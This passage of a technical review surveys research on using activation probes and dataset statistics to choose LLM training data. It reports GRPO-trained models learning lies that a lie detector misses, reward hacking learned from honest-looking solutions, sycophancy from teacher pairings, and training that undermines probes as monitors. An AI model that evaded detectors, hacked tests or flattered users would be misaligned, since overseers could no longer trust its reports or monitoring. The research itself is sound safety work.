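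To measure how much the extra labels helped, the researchers trained models on HH-RLHF with DPO. Training on 50,000 probe labels beat training directly on the 500 human labels for four of five models. For most models, this advantage disappeared when the number of human labels used for direct training rose to between 1,000 and 2,500. The probe therefore saved a few hundred to about 2,000 human labels, which is useful when annotators are scarce but far fewer than the 50,000 labels it produced.

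DPO is sensitive to wrong labels. With Qwen 3 0.6B, the model trained on probe labels won 17% of comparisons against one trained on 50,000 original labels and lost 63%. Label smoothing, which computes the loss as if every label had a fixed chance of being wrong, reduced the share of comparisons lost to 33% when that chance was set to 40%. This probe was actually wrong on about 42% of pairs.

The paper recommends IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two responses instead of widening it without limit. With IPO, models trained on probe labels often beat models trained on the original labels. But on Nectar and UltraFeedback, all ten IPO models trained on probe labels lost to models trained on random labels. If random labels produce the better model, a win over the original labels may mean only that noisy labels limited the damage from IPO training. The DPO results are more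 convincing because probe labels beat random ones in 13 of 15 comparisons.

Keeping only the pairs on which the probe was most confident made the labels slightly more accurate, but the dataset shrank faster than its quality rose, so Galatolo and Beloucif kept every pair. The probe was better at comparing two responses than at judging one, and its scores did not reliably indicate when it was wrong. On HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, the errors were concentrated among pairs of similar length, where the preference is most subjective.

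### Sending suspected lies to a reviewer

A false answer is a lie only if the model has the right answer available, so Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only questions that the model answered correctly without pressure. If a model gives the right year for the Eiffel Tower's completion when asked neutrally, but says 1905 when the user's boss insists on it, ignorance cannot explain the false answer.

Lies are rare in most data, so a developer may have only a few to train a probe on. Tyagi and Heimersheim found that adding many honest examples partly makes up for the shortage. With one to ten lies in the training set, using all 340 honest examples instead of only as many as there were lies raised the AUC of the five best probes by 0.055 on average.

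Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested what happens when such a detector decides who labels the data. They built 65,000 examples, each with a user's question about something in the prompt, a truthful response and a lie. In one, the prompt states that a company's app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened with the app. The truthful response admits what happened, and the other denies it.

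A linear probe, trained on 5% of the data, read Llama-3.1-8B's activations on each response. Two simulated reviewers then labelled the responses. An expensive reviewer who prefers the truth labelled those the probe flagged as lies, and a cheaper one who cannot recognise lies and tends to prefer them labelled the rest. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, the truth 1, and a detected lie −1. The difference in points set the probability of each choice, so the cheaper reviewer chose the lie about 73% of the time.

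If the detector catches a share t of the lies, a lie earns 2 − 3t points on average. Lying should therefore earn more than telling the truth only when the detector catches less than a third of the lies, provided the model cannot tell which lies will go undetected.

Cundy and Gleave trained some models with DPO and others with GRPO, an online reinforcement learning method. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model trained on the labels scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The original model had lied in 22% of its answers. Three of the trained models gave these results:

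| Training method | Lies caught during labelling | Lies told after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

In the second row, a lie earned 0.29 points on average, less than the truth, yet the model almost always lied because it had learned to tell lies that the detector missed. Across the experiments, GRPO models lied in most of their answers when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies. Under DPO, the lying rate rose gradually as the detector became less accurate, and stayed below 25% for realistic detectors.

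DPO trains on fixed pairs of responses, here written by other language models, so the model never receives feedback on its own lies. GRPO scores each new attempt and can reinforce whatever succeeds. In both cases the detector influenced only the labels, but GRPO put much more optimisation pressure on them. The GRPO results are therefore a poor guide to what happens when a developer uses a probe to filter a fixed dataset. The DPO results are closer to that case.

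Under GRPO, the amount of lying also depended on regularisation, a penalty for moving away from a reference model. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a weak penalty led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers, while a strong one brought lying close to zero. The strength of the penalty made much less difference with a detector that caught about 90% of lies. Under DPO, the strength of the penalty made no significant difference.

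When the reward model predicted more accurately which lies the detector would catch, GRPO needed a detector that caught about 75% of lies, rather than about 60%, to produce mostly honest models. Detectors may therefore need to catch a larger share of lies as reward models improve.

The researchers also tried omitting the expensive reviewer and treating every flagged response as a lie. This avoids 48,600 reviews if there are 60,000 lies and 60,000 truthful responses, and the detector catches 80% of the lies and wrongly flags 1% of the truthful responses. Early results were similar to those with the reviewer when the detector caught 80–90% of lies, but at higher detection rates lying increased again. To catch nearly every lie, the detector must flag more truthful responses, and without a reviewer these are wrongly labeled as lies. False alarms also become wrong labels when a developer swaps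 every disputed pair.

In this dataset, checking 48,600 responses at random would also have discouraged lying, because half of the responses were lies and random checks would have caught about 40% of the lies. The detector is more valuable when lies are rare. If 5% of 120,000 responses were lies and the developer needed 300 of them to train an equally accurate detector, finding those 300 would take about 6,000 random reviews. The detector would then flag about another 5,940 responses to review. Together, these 11,940 reviews would catch around 80% of the lies, compared with 10% for the same number of random reviews.

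Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector that catches over 90% of lies, methods such as DPO, strong regularisation towards an honest model, and a held-out detector to check whether the trained model has adapted to the first detector. Their evidence comes from one dataset and models with at most eight billion weights, all of which had already been trained for honesty.

### When the text misleads the judge

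Length and polish can mislead a judge that reads only the text. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 language models as judges on LLMBar, a benchmark whose hard questions pair a better answer with a worse one that looks better. The judges agreed with the human labels 46% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. A probe trained on the same judges' activations agreed with the labels 85% of the time.

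Always choosing the shorter answer would score 80% on these questions. But after the researchers removed the effects of length and eight other surface features, the probe still scored 69%, compared with 51% when they shuffled the labels. The judges' activations evidently held information about quality that their verdicts did not reflect.

Reading the activations does not always help. Across eight benchmarks, the probe's advantage tended to be larger where answer length alone better predicted the human labels (rank correlation 0.90). On HH-RLHF and JudgeBench, where length has almost no predictive value, the probe was slightly less accurate than the judge's verdicts averaged over both orders of the answers. A developer can check how well length predicts the labels on a small labelled sample before training a probe.

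Mukherjee and Sitaram labelled preference pairs with the judge's verdict, the probe or the original human choice, and trained small models on each version with DPO. Training on the probe's labels worked better than training on the judge's in four of five combinations of benchmark, judge and trained model, and about equally well in the fifth. In one combination from LLMBar, accuracy on held-out human labels was 46% after training on the judge's labels, 79% with the probe's and 83% with human labels. On RewardBench 2, the gains from using the probe's labels instead of the judge's were between 1 and 2.5 percentage points.

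Length predicts the labels better on these two benchmarks than on the others, and the tests came from the same benchmarks as the training pairs. Part of the gain may therefore come from learning which length is usually right. The probe was also trained on human labels, which the judge's verdicts did not use. With the same labels, fine-tuning the judge with LoRA raised its average accuracy from 55% to 72%, while the probe reached only 63%. However, a probe takes far less compute than fine-tuning and leaves the judge unchanged.

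A text classifier should be enough when the relevant property is visible in the text. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, had Gemma-3-1B write five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments, then paired the least toxic reply with the most toxic one. After DPO, the share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 11% when the pairs were chosen using labels from a classifier, and to 14% using labels from a probe. The same classifier graded the results, which biases the comparison in its favour, and the gap is only three replies in a test of 100. The experiment shows that training on probe labels can reduce toxicity, but not which labels are better.

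A pair should get extra weight when the human label and the probe agree with each other but not with the judge, because it can teach the model that the better-looking answer is sometimes worse. Neither study tested this. When there is no human label, upweighting pairs on which the probe and judge disagree would be risky on a dataset such as HH-RLHF, where the probe is no more accurate than the judge. Examples with harmful hidden properties need less weight or none, such as the obedient-agent conversations that Llama Guard mostly missed and a gradient score caught.

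### Unfamiliar examples

Two probes can agree on all their training data and still disagree on other texts. The two-number probe from the start scores an activation (a, b) as 3a − 2b, with a threshold of 3.5, and classifies its four training texts correctly. So does a probe that only checks whether a is above 2, because a is 3 or 5 in the harmful texts and 1 in the harmless ones. But a new text at (6, 9) scores 0 on the first probe, which classifies it as harmless, while the second classifies it as harmful. The new text is far from all four examples, so the training data gives no reason to trust either result. A developer could set the text aside until someone has labelled similar ones.

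No published study appears to have selected safety data by disagreement among several probes. Wehner and Fritz trained ten probes for toxicity on separate samples. The probes pointed in quite different directions, so their disagreements might have been informative, but the researchers averaged the scores. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* suggests running 50 or more probes for different concepts at once, since they may fail in different ways, but for monitoring rather than data selection. A probe for deception and one for pressure can disagree and both be right, so only disagreement between probes for the same property is evidence that an example is unfamiliar.

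Reward models offer the nearest comparison. *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (2025) used several of them to select the best- and worst-scoring 4,000 examples from a medical dataset. Training on the best examples always produced a safer model than training on the worst, but how safe it was depended on which reward model selected the examples. Yeh and Li found that their six reward models tended to disagree on pairs in which both responses were harmful, while a single judge had to pick one response and kept the pair about half the time. This supports setting contested examples aside, although the disagreement there reflected bad pairs rather than unfamiliar ones.

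Researchers have tested a related idea for reducing hallucination, in which a model states false facts with confidence. Earlier work had found that fine-tuning on facts a model does not know encourages this. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less*, therefore select examples that the model already finds familiar. Their method, NOVA, has the model answer each instruction several times before fine-tuning and combines two measurements:

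- It takes the final-layer activation of each answer's last token and measures how widely these activations spread. A small spread suggests that the model knows the subject.
- Another model groups the answers by meaning and finds the group that best matches the training response. If six of ten answers are in that group, the response scores 0.6.

Familiarity is the second number divided by the first. NOVA then averages each example's familiarity rank with its quality rank, which comes from a separate reward model.

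Si and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on a version of Alpaca with responses from GPT-4. Training on only the 5% of examples that NOVA ranked highest, rather than the full dataset, raised a factual accuracy score for generated biographies from 41.9 to 50.5. Three other methods that selected 5% of the data without considering familiarity scored between 46.7 and 47.2, so more than half of the improvement did not depend on familiarity. Selecting by familiarity alone raised accuracy further, to 55.6, but lowered the model's MT-Bench score from 64.6 to 48.6, so a developer who uses familiarity needs to check quality separately.

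The internal signal contributed little to these results. Replacing the activations with text embeddings from a commercial model lowered the accuracy score by only 0.7 points, to 49.8. Familiarity also cannot distinguish a mistake in the data from a correction of the model's own mistake. In both cases the training response contradicts the model's consistent answers, so NOVA tends to discard it.

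## What a dataset teaches as a whole

Every method so far scores each example separately, so that a developer can find the worst ones and deal with them. That works only if some examples are much worse than others, but a model can also pick up a bad habit from a weak tendency throughout its training data.

### Concentrated and diffuse causes

Suppose that training on 250,000 preference pairs makes a bad behaviour 20 percentage points more common, and that the effects of the pairs add up. If 2,500 pairs cause the whole rise, a developer who finds them can prevent it by removing 1% of the data. If every pair contributes equally, each adds 0.00008 points, and removing any 60,000 pairs prevents only 4.8 points of the rise. Real effects also tend to level off as data is added. If any 75,000 pairs are enough to produce the full rise, removing 60,000 prevents none of it, because 190,000 remain.

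A cause spread across many pairs can be obvious in the dataset as a whole but invisible in each pair. Suppose a score measures how much more the chosen response shows some trait than the rejected one, and the scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 1. Only 50.8% of the pairs then have a positive score, so a single pair is almost no evidence that chosen responses tend to show more of the trait. But the average of 250,000 scores has a standard error of 0.002, so the mean is ten standard errors above zero.

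### Reading a dataset before training

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, use statistical tests of this kind to predict what DPO will teach a model. They studied Dolci, the collection of about 260,000 preference pairs behind Olmo 3. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci's supervised data and trained a sparse autoencoder on the resulting model's activations. Many of its 65,000 or so features were too narrow to describe a behaviour, so the researchers grouped features that tend to be active together into 814 clusters. They then tested the pairs in three steps:

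- They sorted the pairs into groups according to which clusters were active in either response, ignoring which response was the chosen one.
- For each pair and cluster, they counted the features active only in the chosen response, subtracted the number active only in the rejected one, and divided by the size of the cluster.
- They compared each group's average with the average of all other pairs, and kept the differences that had the same sign in both halves of the data.

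If a cluster has four features, and two are active only in the chosen response, one is active in both responses and one is active in neither, the pair scores (2 − 0) / 4 = 0.5. The sorting must not depend on which response was chosen, or the test would find differences that the sorting itself created. Comparing with all other pairs cancels out general differences, such as chosen responses being longer and therefore activating more features.

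A second analysis groups the prompts by their features and tests which response features the labels favour within each group. This can distinguish a dataset that rewards refusing dangerous requests from one that rewards refusing harmless requests for advice.

To check the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues ran DPO and measured how the features in the model's own responses changed. The first analysis predicted these changes with an R² of 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit. The second reached 0.58, partly because many of its prompt groups each contain only about 260 pairs, or 0.1% of the data.

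The 0.9 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model answered prompts from Dolci itself and the same features supplied both the prediction and the measurement. DPO trains a model to favour the chosen responses on exactly these prompts, so a good fit mainly confirms that the clusters capture what separates chosen from rejected responses. In *Predictive Data Debugging*, which announces the work and a product being built on it, Goodfire claims an advantage over having a language model read the dataset, since the language model would have to guess what training will teach. The paper's main results don't include this comparison.

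What the method uncovered is more persuasive. One group of pairs rewarded compliance with dangerous requests presented as fiction, and separate safety tests confirmed the prediction. After DPO, models from several families refused fewer harmful requests than before. They also refused fewer harmless ones, so part of the change was a general shift towards compliance. The analysis of prompts found narrower habits that few developers would think to test for:

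- When users asked for resources on sensitive topics, the model added many more links, nearly all of them invented.
- It praised users who sent nonsensical questions about physics, where the earlier version had answered neutrally.
- It became keen to write a peculiar genre of fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

### Training as a tilt

Bhalla and colleagues base their remedies on a standard result about training with a reward. If training maximises a reward r while a penalty of strength β keeps the model close to its starting point, the ideal outcome is

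p*(y | x) = p_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Here p_ref is the starting model, y is a response to prompt x, and Z(x) rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. The resulting distribution is called an exponential tilt of p_ref. DPO's ideal outcome has the same form, with a reward implied by the preference labels.

Suppose the starting model includes links in 20% of its answers, and the labels imply a reward 0.2 higher for answers with links. If β is 0.1, the tilt multiplies the probability of answers with links by e², or about 7.4, relative to the other answers. Their share rises to (0.2 × 7.4) / (0.2 × 7.4 + 0.8), or about 65%.

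If the reward is a sum of terms for separate concepts, such as accuracy, politeness and links, each term multiplies the probability by its own factor. A developer can then cancel one factor and keep the others, which Bhalla and colleagues call "explaining away" a concept. To cancel the links factor, the developer can subtract the links term from the reward or supply the factor of 7.4 from another source during training, such as a temporary instruction. If the instruction already makes the model include links 65% of the time, training has no need to change the weights to add links, and the share returns to 20% when the instruction is removed.

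This calculation describes an optimum that real training only approaches. It also assumes that the concepts are independent, which often fails in practice.

### Four ways to act on an unwanted concept

| Method | What it changes during training |
|---|---|
| Data filtering | Leaves out the examples, or single tokens, that express the concept |
| Reward shaping | Subtracts the concept's score from the reward |
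| Steering | Adds the concept's direction to the model's activations |
| Inoculation prompting | Adds a request for the concept to the prompts |

Bhalla and colleagues first compared the methods on traits they had planted in 5% of the prompts, such as cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence and a habit of mentioning goblins. Without any of these methods, the model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated questions. All four methods reduced the traits substantially. The filter worked on individual tokens, because removing every planted example would have restored the original dataset. It was less reliable than the other methods for broad traits like formality, which affect the wording of the whole response.

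Token filtering did much better on formatting, where the unwanted concept occupies a few identifiable tokens. Along with reward shaping, it was the best way to stop DPO from increasing bold type, tables, emojis, horizontal rules and dashes. But filtering out one kind of formatting usually reduced the others too, because many of the probes detected decorated text in general. Filtering with sparse autoencoder features was more specific but less effective, perhaps because the model represents bold type with several features and the filter used only some of them.

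In safety tests on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, only reward shaping fairly consistently raised refusals of harmful requests without raising refusals of harmless ones. It makes the internal score part of the training objective, which is a stronger use of the score than choosing data. Filtering can at most remove a lesson from the data, but reward shaping can teach the opposite lesson if the reward term has a large enough weight. Steering towards refusal on the chosen responses worked poorly and made the refusal direction less effective at changing the trained model's behaviour. Inoculation prompts brought no consistent improvement.

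The narrow habits were the hardest to remove. The best intervention reduced all four that the researchers tested, but only the drop in invented links was statistically significant, and even those links remained more common than before DPO. Filtering out the fan fiction by matching text patterns did not stop the model from becoming more likely to write it. The researchers then found a much larger group of similar stories in the supervised data, so DPO may have been amplifying something the model had already learned. Flattery about physics is also hard to isolate with a method that treats flattery as a single independent concept, because it combines a subject with a manner.

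### Requesting the unwanted behaviour

Inoculation prompting doesn't require the developer to know which examples are responsible, so it is a natural candidate when the cause is spread across many of them. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated it on mathematics answers rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught GPT-4.1 both habits. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English after the instruction was removed, but often still in capitals. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts nearly eliminated the emergent misalignment caused by three datasets, including one of insecure code, and the models still learned the narrow task.

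The tilt gives a measure of what the instruction does. For an instruction s, define the prompt shift of a response as

A(x, y) = log p_ref(y | x, s) − log p_ref(y | x)

which is positive if the instruction makes the response more likely. Training with the instruction in place reduces the reward left to learn by β × A. In the example with links, the shift is log(0.65 / 0.2) = 1.18 for answers with links and log(0.35 / 0.8) = −0.83 for the others. The difference is 2.0, and multiplying it by 0.1 gives 0.2, exactly the reward to be cancelled.

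An instruction should therefore work better the more strongly it elicits the behaviour. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between how strongly an instruction elicited the behaviour and how well it worked in four settings. In a fifth, none of their instructions elicited the behaviour from the untrained model, yet they still worked. That setting involved reward hacking, or exploiting the way a task is graded instead of doing the task. They trained a Qwen model only on programs written to pass one visible test and fail otherwise. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote correct programs more often than before training. Small changes in wording can also matter. For reducing sycophancy, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning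 with "Respond".

A more serious problem is that a trigger may still bring the behaviour back. In one experiment in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), fine-tuning had led models to claim to be Adolf Hitler. After training with an inoculation prompt, none did so by default, but they made the claim in 90% of answers when the prompt was used again, and slight paraphrases had a similar effect. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports the same weakness in a related method, where a cue resembling the training prompts raised misalignment from 0.21 to 0.51. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts were most likely to bring a behaviour back when they produced activations similar to those in training, and that similarity of wording was a poorer predictor.

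Some of the apparent success of inoculation prompting may come from tying everything the model learned to the training prompt. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* tested this by varying the wording of the instruction during training. The wanted traits then carried over better to ordinary prompts, but so did the unwanted ones.

### Sycophancy from neutral pairs

Dolci also contains the clearest diffuse cause in a real dataset. Blank and colleagues, whose failed attempt to filter sycophancy out of Olmo 3 was described earlier, measured how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure. They took 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then challenged each answer in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." Olmo 3 abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards.

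Nothing in the data obviously teaches this. Only 4% of the pairs involve several turns of conversation, and the user corrects a fact in only 11 of those. In those 11, both responses make the requested change and the chosen one is simply better. A language model judge found that 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones agreed with a view the user had expressed. When exactly one response endorsed a false claim, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time. Someone reading these pairs would conclude that they discourage sycophancy.

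The cause lay in which models had written the responses. For half of Dolci, the developers had Qwen3-32B write every chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B write every rejected one, on the theory that a model can learn from the difference in quality. The larger model is also 22.5 times as sycophantic on this test. Blank and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on this half of the data, once as it was and once with the labels reversed:

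| Training data | Gives way under pressure |
|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 12% |
| Qwen3-32B chosen, Qwen3-0.6B rejected | 35% |
| Qwen3-0.6B chosen, Qwen3-32B rejected | 0.6% |

They then trained 15 models on responses from different pairs of teachers, the models that write the responses. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates predicted the student's rate with an R² of 0.76. The tilt suggests why a ratio should matter. If one teacher writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best accounts for the labels is log( p_chosen teacher(y) / p_rejected teacher(y) ). DPO therefore pushes the student towards whatever the first teacher does more often than the second, whether or not it makes the responses better. Training on the chosen responses alone produced less than half the increase that DPO did. Six other methods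 that learn from a contrast produced at least as large an increase as DPO.

The correlation does not prove that the teachers' sycophancy itself passes to the student. Larger models are often more sycophantic, and Blank and colleagues drew each pair of teachers from one model family, so the ratio also tracks the difference in size. Students may be learning to resemble a larger model in general, with sycophancy as one consequence. Reversing the labels cannot show which difference is responsible, because it reverses the differences in sycophancy and size together.

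Whichever explanation is right, the signal seems to be spread across many pairs, which would explain why removing up to 60,000 of them barely helped. About 75,000 randomly chosen pairs produced the full increase in sycophancy, so a developer could discard over 70% of Dolci at random and still get a sycophantic model.

The opposite test, selecting the pairs that should teach a trait most strongly, gave a matching result. Logit-linear selection ranks preference pairs by the prompt shift of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, using an instruction that describes the trait. On Tulu 2.5, an older preference dataset, training on the 25,000 highest-ranked pairs produced a more sycophantic model than training on 25,000 random ones. But a ranking is useful only if the examples differ in what they teach, and on the part of Dolci with two fixed teachers, the same comparison showed a gap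 of under three points or none.

Bhalla and colleagues studied the same dataset and missed this effect. Apart from the cluster about physics, they found few pairs with clearly sycophantic responses, and DPO hardly changed Llama's scores on existing sycophancy benchmarks. The choice of model probably does not explain the conflict, because sycophancy more than doubled when Blank and colleagues trained another version of Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci. The two teams measured different things, and abandoning a correct answer when a user challenges it may involve features that the responses in Dolci rarely activate. Testing a whole dataset for differences can reveal a diffuse tendency only if some feature captures it in the responses.

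### Traits hidden in unrelated data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described an extreme case, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) reproduced the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. A teacher model receives a system prompt saying that it loves cats, and then continues sequences of three-digit numbers. The researchers discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators. They then train a copy of the same model, without the system prompt, on 10,000 of the remaining sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy names cats more often than it did before training.

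*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains how numbers can carry a preference. The system prompt shifts the teacher's activations along a particular direction, which slightly changes everything the teacher writes, including its choice of digits. The student starts with the same weights, so learning the same shift helps it reproduce those digits. The shift then also affects its answers about animals. When the researchers removed the direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, nearly all the effect disappeared, even though the system prompt was still there. Undoing the student's own shift along the direction it had learned removed more than half the preference.

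The gradients of the training examples had a small but consistent component along the direction. Adam, which rescales the update for each weight, let this component build up over many examples. Plain gradient descent did not, because a few weights with very large gradients dominated the updates. Removing the highest-scoring examples would do little to reduce the effect, since it comes from a component that nearly all the training examples share.

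Subliminal learning has limits that make it less alarming for ordinary fine-tuning. It rarely works between different models, because they represent the same concept with different directions. Nief and colleagues found that it disappears when training changes all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter, and that it depends on the context. In one of their tests, the student model named wolves 50.4% of the time with the system prompt it had seen in training, but only 12.9% of the time without a system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training.

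Selected preference data can overcome the limit on transfer between models. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), subsets of Tulu 2.5 chosen by logit-linear selection made several different student models more sycophantic or more misaligned. The paper's own method, SALVE, detected both traits by searching for a text that describes what a dataset has taught a student. Testing a student for a single trait would be less reliable, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often acquire the teacher's trait along with similar ones.

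### Reward hacking from honest answers

Filtering by outcome can fail even when the filter makes no mistakes. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each included one incorrect test case. A system prompt told the model to pass all the tests, even if it had to write special code for the incorrect one, and the model hacked the tests this way 28% of the time. The researchers sampled ten solutions to each problem and kept only honest ones, checking them with a language model judge and by hand. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these 146 examples without the system prompt. On new problems of the same kind, it hacked significantly more often than before. Training on the same honest solutions with the system prompt left in place made it hack less.

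The training examples included the model's reasoning, and a judge found that in 32% of them the model stated an intention to pass the tests. In one, the model reasoned that special code might be needed and then wrote a correct function. The model had apparently learned to think about passing the tests, and on new problems this led it to hack more often. The same data also made GPT-4o hack more. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini already hacked often and did so less after training, but still more than when the system prompt stayed in place. The effect therefore does not require teacher and student to be the same model, whereas subliminal learning usually does.

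Azarbal and colleagues report that training on honest solutions produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on hacks alone. That comparison exaggerates the effect, because the training on hacks kept the system prompt that asked for them, which would have worked as an inoculation. They also did not train on the code without the reasoning, so it is unclear whether a filter that also read the reasoning would have prevented the problem.

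This is the reverse of inoculation, which adds a request that was absent when the responses were written, leaving less for the weights to learn. Here, and in the experiment with cats, a request shaped the responses and was then deleted, so training had to change the weights to make up for its absence. In terms of the tilt, deleting the request adds β × A to the reward instead of subtracting it. Filtering out the hacks removes the responses with the most visible shift, but the request also made many of the remaining responses more likely.

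### Changing the source

When the cause is spread across the dataset, a developer can look for it in how the data was made. The developer can start by keeping each response together with the prompt that produced it in the training example, or at least by not generating data under instructions that encourage bad behaviour. Using a teacher from a different model family than the student should also help with subliminal traits, but it would not prevent the transfer of hacking or sycophancy.

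For preference data, Blank and colleagues recommend choosing teachers with similar rates of sycophancy. Measuring a teacher takes 11,000 challenges to its answers, far fewer than the 520,000 responses in Dolci. But if larger models are usually both better and more sycophantic, matching the teachers may also reduce the difference in quality that the student is meant to learn from. Reversing the labels is no solution, because it would reward the worse answers.

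As a practical alternative, Blank and colleagues suggest having a judge pick the chosen and rejected responses from a large pool of models, so that no single model writes all the chosen responses or all the rejected ones. Tülu 3's developers made their preference data this way, and training on it with DPO slightly reduced sycophancy. When Blank and colleagues kept the same prompts but replaced the responses with ones from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, sycophancy more than doubled. The half of Dolci that came from a pool of 23 models still increased Olmo 3's sycophancy, though less than half as much as the full dataset did. This is probably because a judge looking for the best answer often picks one from a large and relatively sycophantic model.

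## Selecting data as a form of optimisation

After using a probe to choose data, a developer may no longer be able to trust it as a monitor. This depends partly on optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly a procedure favours data or models that score well on the probe. Much of the evidence that training can make a probe unreliable comes from experiments that apply far more pressure than a filter does.

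### Six ways to use a probe

The table starts with the use that presses on the probe most directly.

| Use of the probe | What reaches the weights |
|---|---|
| Adding its score to the loss | How to move each activation so that the score falls |
| Adding its score to a reward | One number for each response the model writes |
| Dropping flagged responses during reinforcement learning | Which of the model's own responses are missing |
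| Filtering a fixed dataset once | Which of other authors' texts are missing |
| Choosing between finished models | Nothing during training |
| Auditing without acting on the result | Nothing |

When the score is part of the loss, training can differentiate it. The earlier two-number probe scored an activation (a, b) as 3a − 2b. The derivative of that score is (3, −2), the same as the probe's coefficients, so every training step pushes a down and b up in the ratio 3 to 2. This can lower the score without changing the model's output.

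In a reinforcement learning method such as GRPO, each response changes the weights according to how its reward compares with the average for the same prompt:

update = (reward − average reward) × ∇ log p(response)

Subtracting the probe's score from the reward changes only the factor that multiplies the gradient. The gradient itself is the same as it would be without a probe, so the update doesn't identify the activations the probe reads. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* uses probes to reward a model for correcting its own false claims. It further weakens the link between the trained model's activations and the reward by running the probes on a frozen copy of the starting model as it processes the trained model's text. A change in the trained model's activations can then affect the reward only by changing that text.

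Dropping a flagged response sets its update to zero, so the response becomes less likely only when others become more likely, whereas a penalty can lower its probability directly. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains why dropping is more stable. With negative rewards, the objective can keep improving as a response's log-probability falls without limit, and this can ruin the model. Removing the negative examples gives the objective an upper bound.

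A filter on a fixed dataset also can only remove texts. But other authors wrote those texts, so the model in training is never scored on its own writing. The probe also usually reads the activations of the starting model, as with Goodfire's frozen copy.

A developer can instead train several models without the probe and keep one that passes it. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* gives an example in which 90% of the available training ideas produce misaligned models, and a test passes 90% of the aligned ones. If the test also passes 10% of the misaligned models, half of the models that pass are aligned, up from a tenth before testing. The other half pass because of the test's ordinary error rate, since no model has learned to pass it.

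An audit puts no optimisation pressure on a model until somebody acts on the results. A comment on *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, an essay in favour of using internal signals in training, describes a cautious way to act on them. The developer monitors an internal measure of reward hacking, stops training when it rises, fixes the tasks that the model was exploiting, and restarts from a point before the rise. The model could still develop a hack that the measure doesn't detect, but training would not have rewarded the model for escaping detection. However, a developer who repeats this process until the measure stays flat is selecting for a flat measure, so there is still a small amount of pressure.

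Signals used in training and signals kept for checking are also less separate than the table implies. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues that ordinary training objectives already contain many partial measures of alignment. By the same reasoning, filtering data with a toxicity probe also selects, to some degree, on every other probe whose scores correlate with it.

### Why a filter counts

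Fine-tuning on examples that pass a filter makes the model's own output more likely to pass it. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), following earlier work by Qin and Springenberg, proves this for a reward that is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. The proof also holds if the reward is 1 for passing a probe.

Let p_data be the distribution that the unfiltered examples came from, p the model's distribution, and u the ratio p(y) / p_data(y) for a response y. If the model writes only things that could have appeared in the data, then

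chance that the model passes = average over the data of [ pass(y) × u ]

where pass(y) is 1 or 0. Since u is never smaller than 1 + log u,

chance that the model passes ≥ average over the data of [ pass(y) × (1 + log p(y) − log p_data(y)) ]

Only log p(y) depends on the weights, and fine-tuning on the filtered data raises its average over the examples that pass the filter. Fine-tuning this way therefore optimises a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective.

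The bound is exact when u is 1 but loosens as the model moves away from the data. When u is 10, for example, 1 + log u is only 3.3. Reinforcement learning keeps measuring the model's real passing rate, while fine-tuning on a fixed set keeps improving an estimate that the original data supports less and less. So choosing data with a probe does optimise against the probe, and what matters is how strongly.

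### Counting the pressure in bits

If a filter keeps a fraction p of the data, each remaining example's share of the dataset grows by a factor of 1/p. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the filtered dataset from the original, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, is therefore log₂(1/p) bits.

| Data removed | Shift in bits | Largest possible growth in any kind of example |
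|---|---|---|
| 30,000 of 378,000 pairs | 0.12 | 1.09 times |
| 20% | 0.32 | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 1 | 2 times |
| 95% | 4.3 | 20 times |

The first row is the filter Goodfire applied to OLMo 2's preference data, the second is SafeTulu's filter, and the last is the selection in LESS and NOVA.

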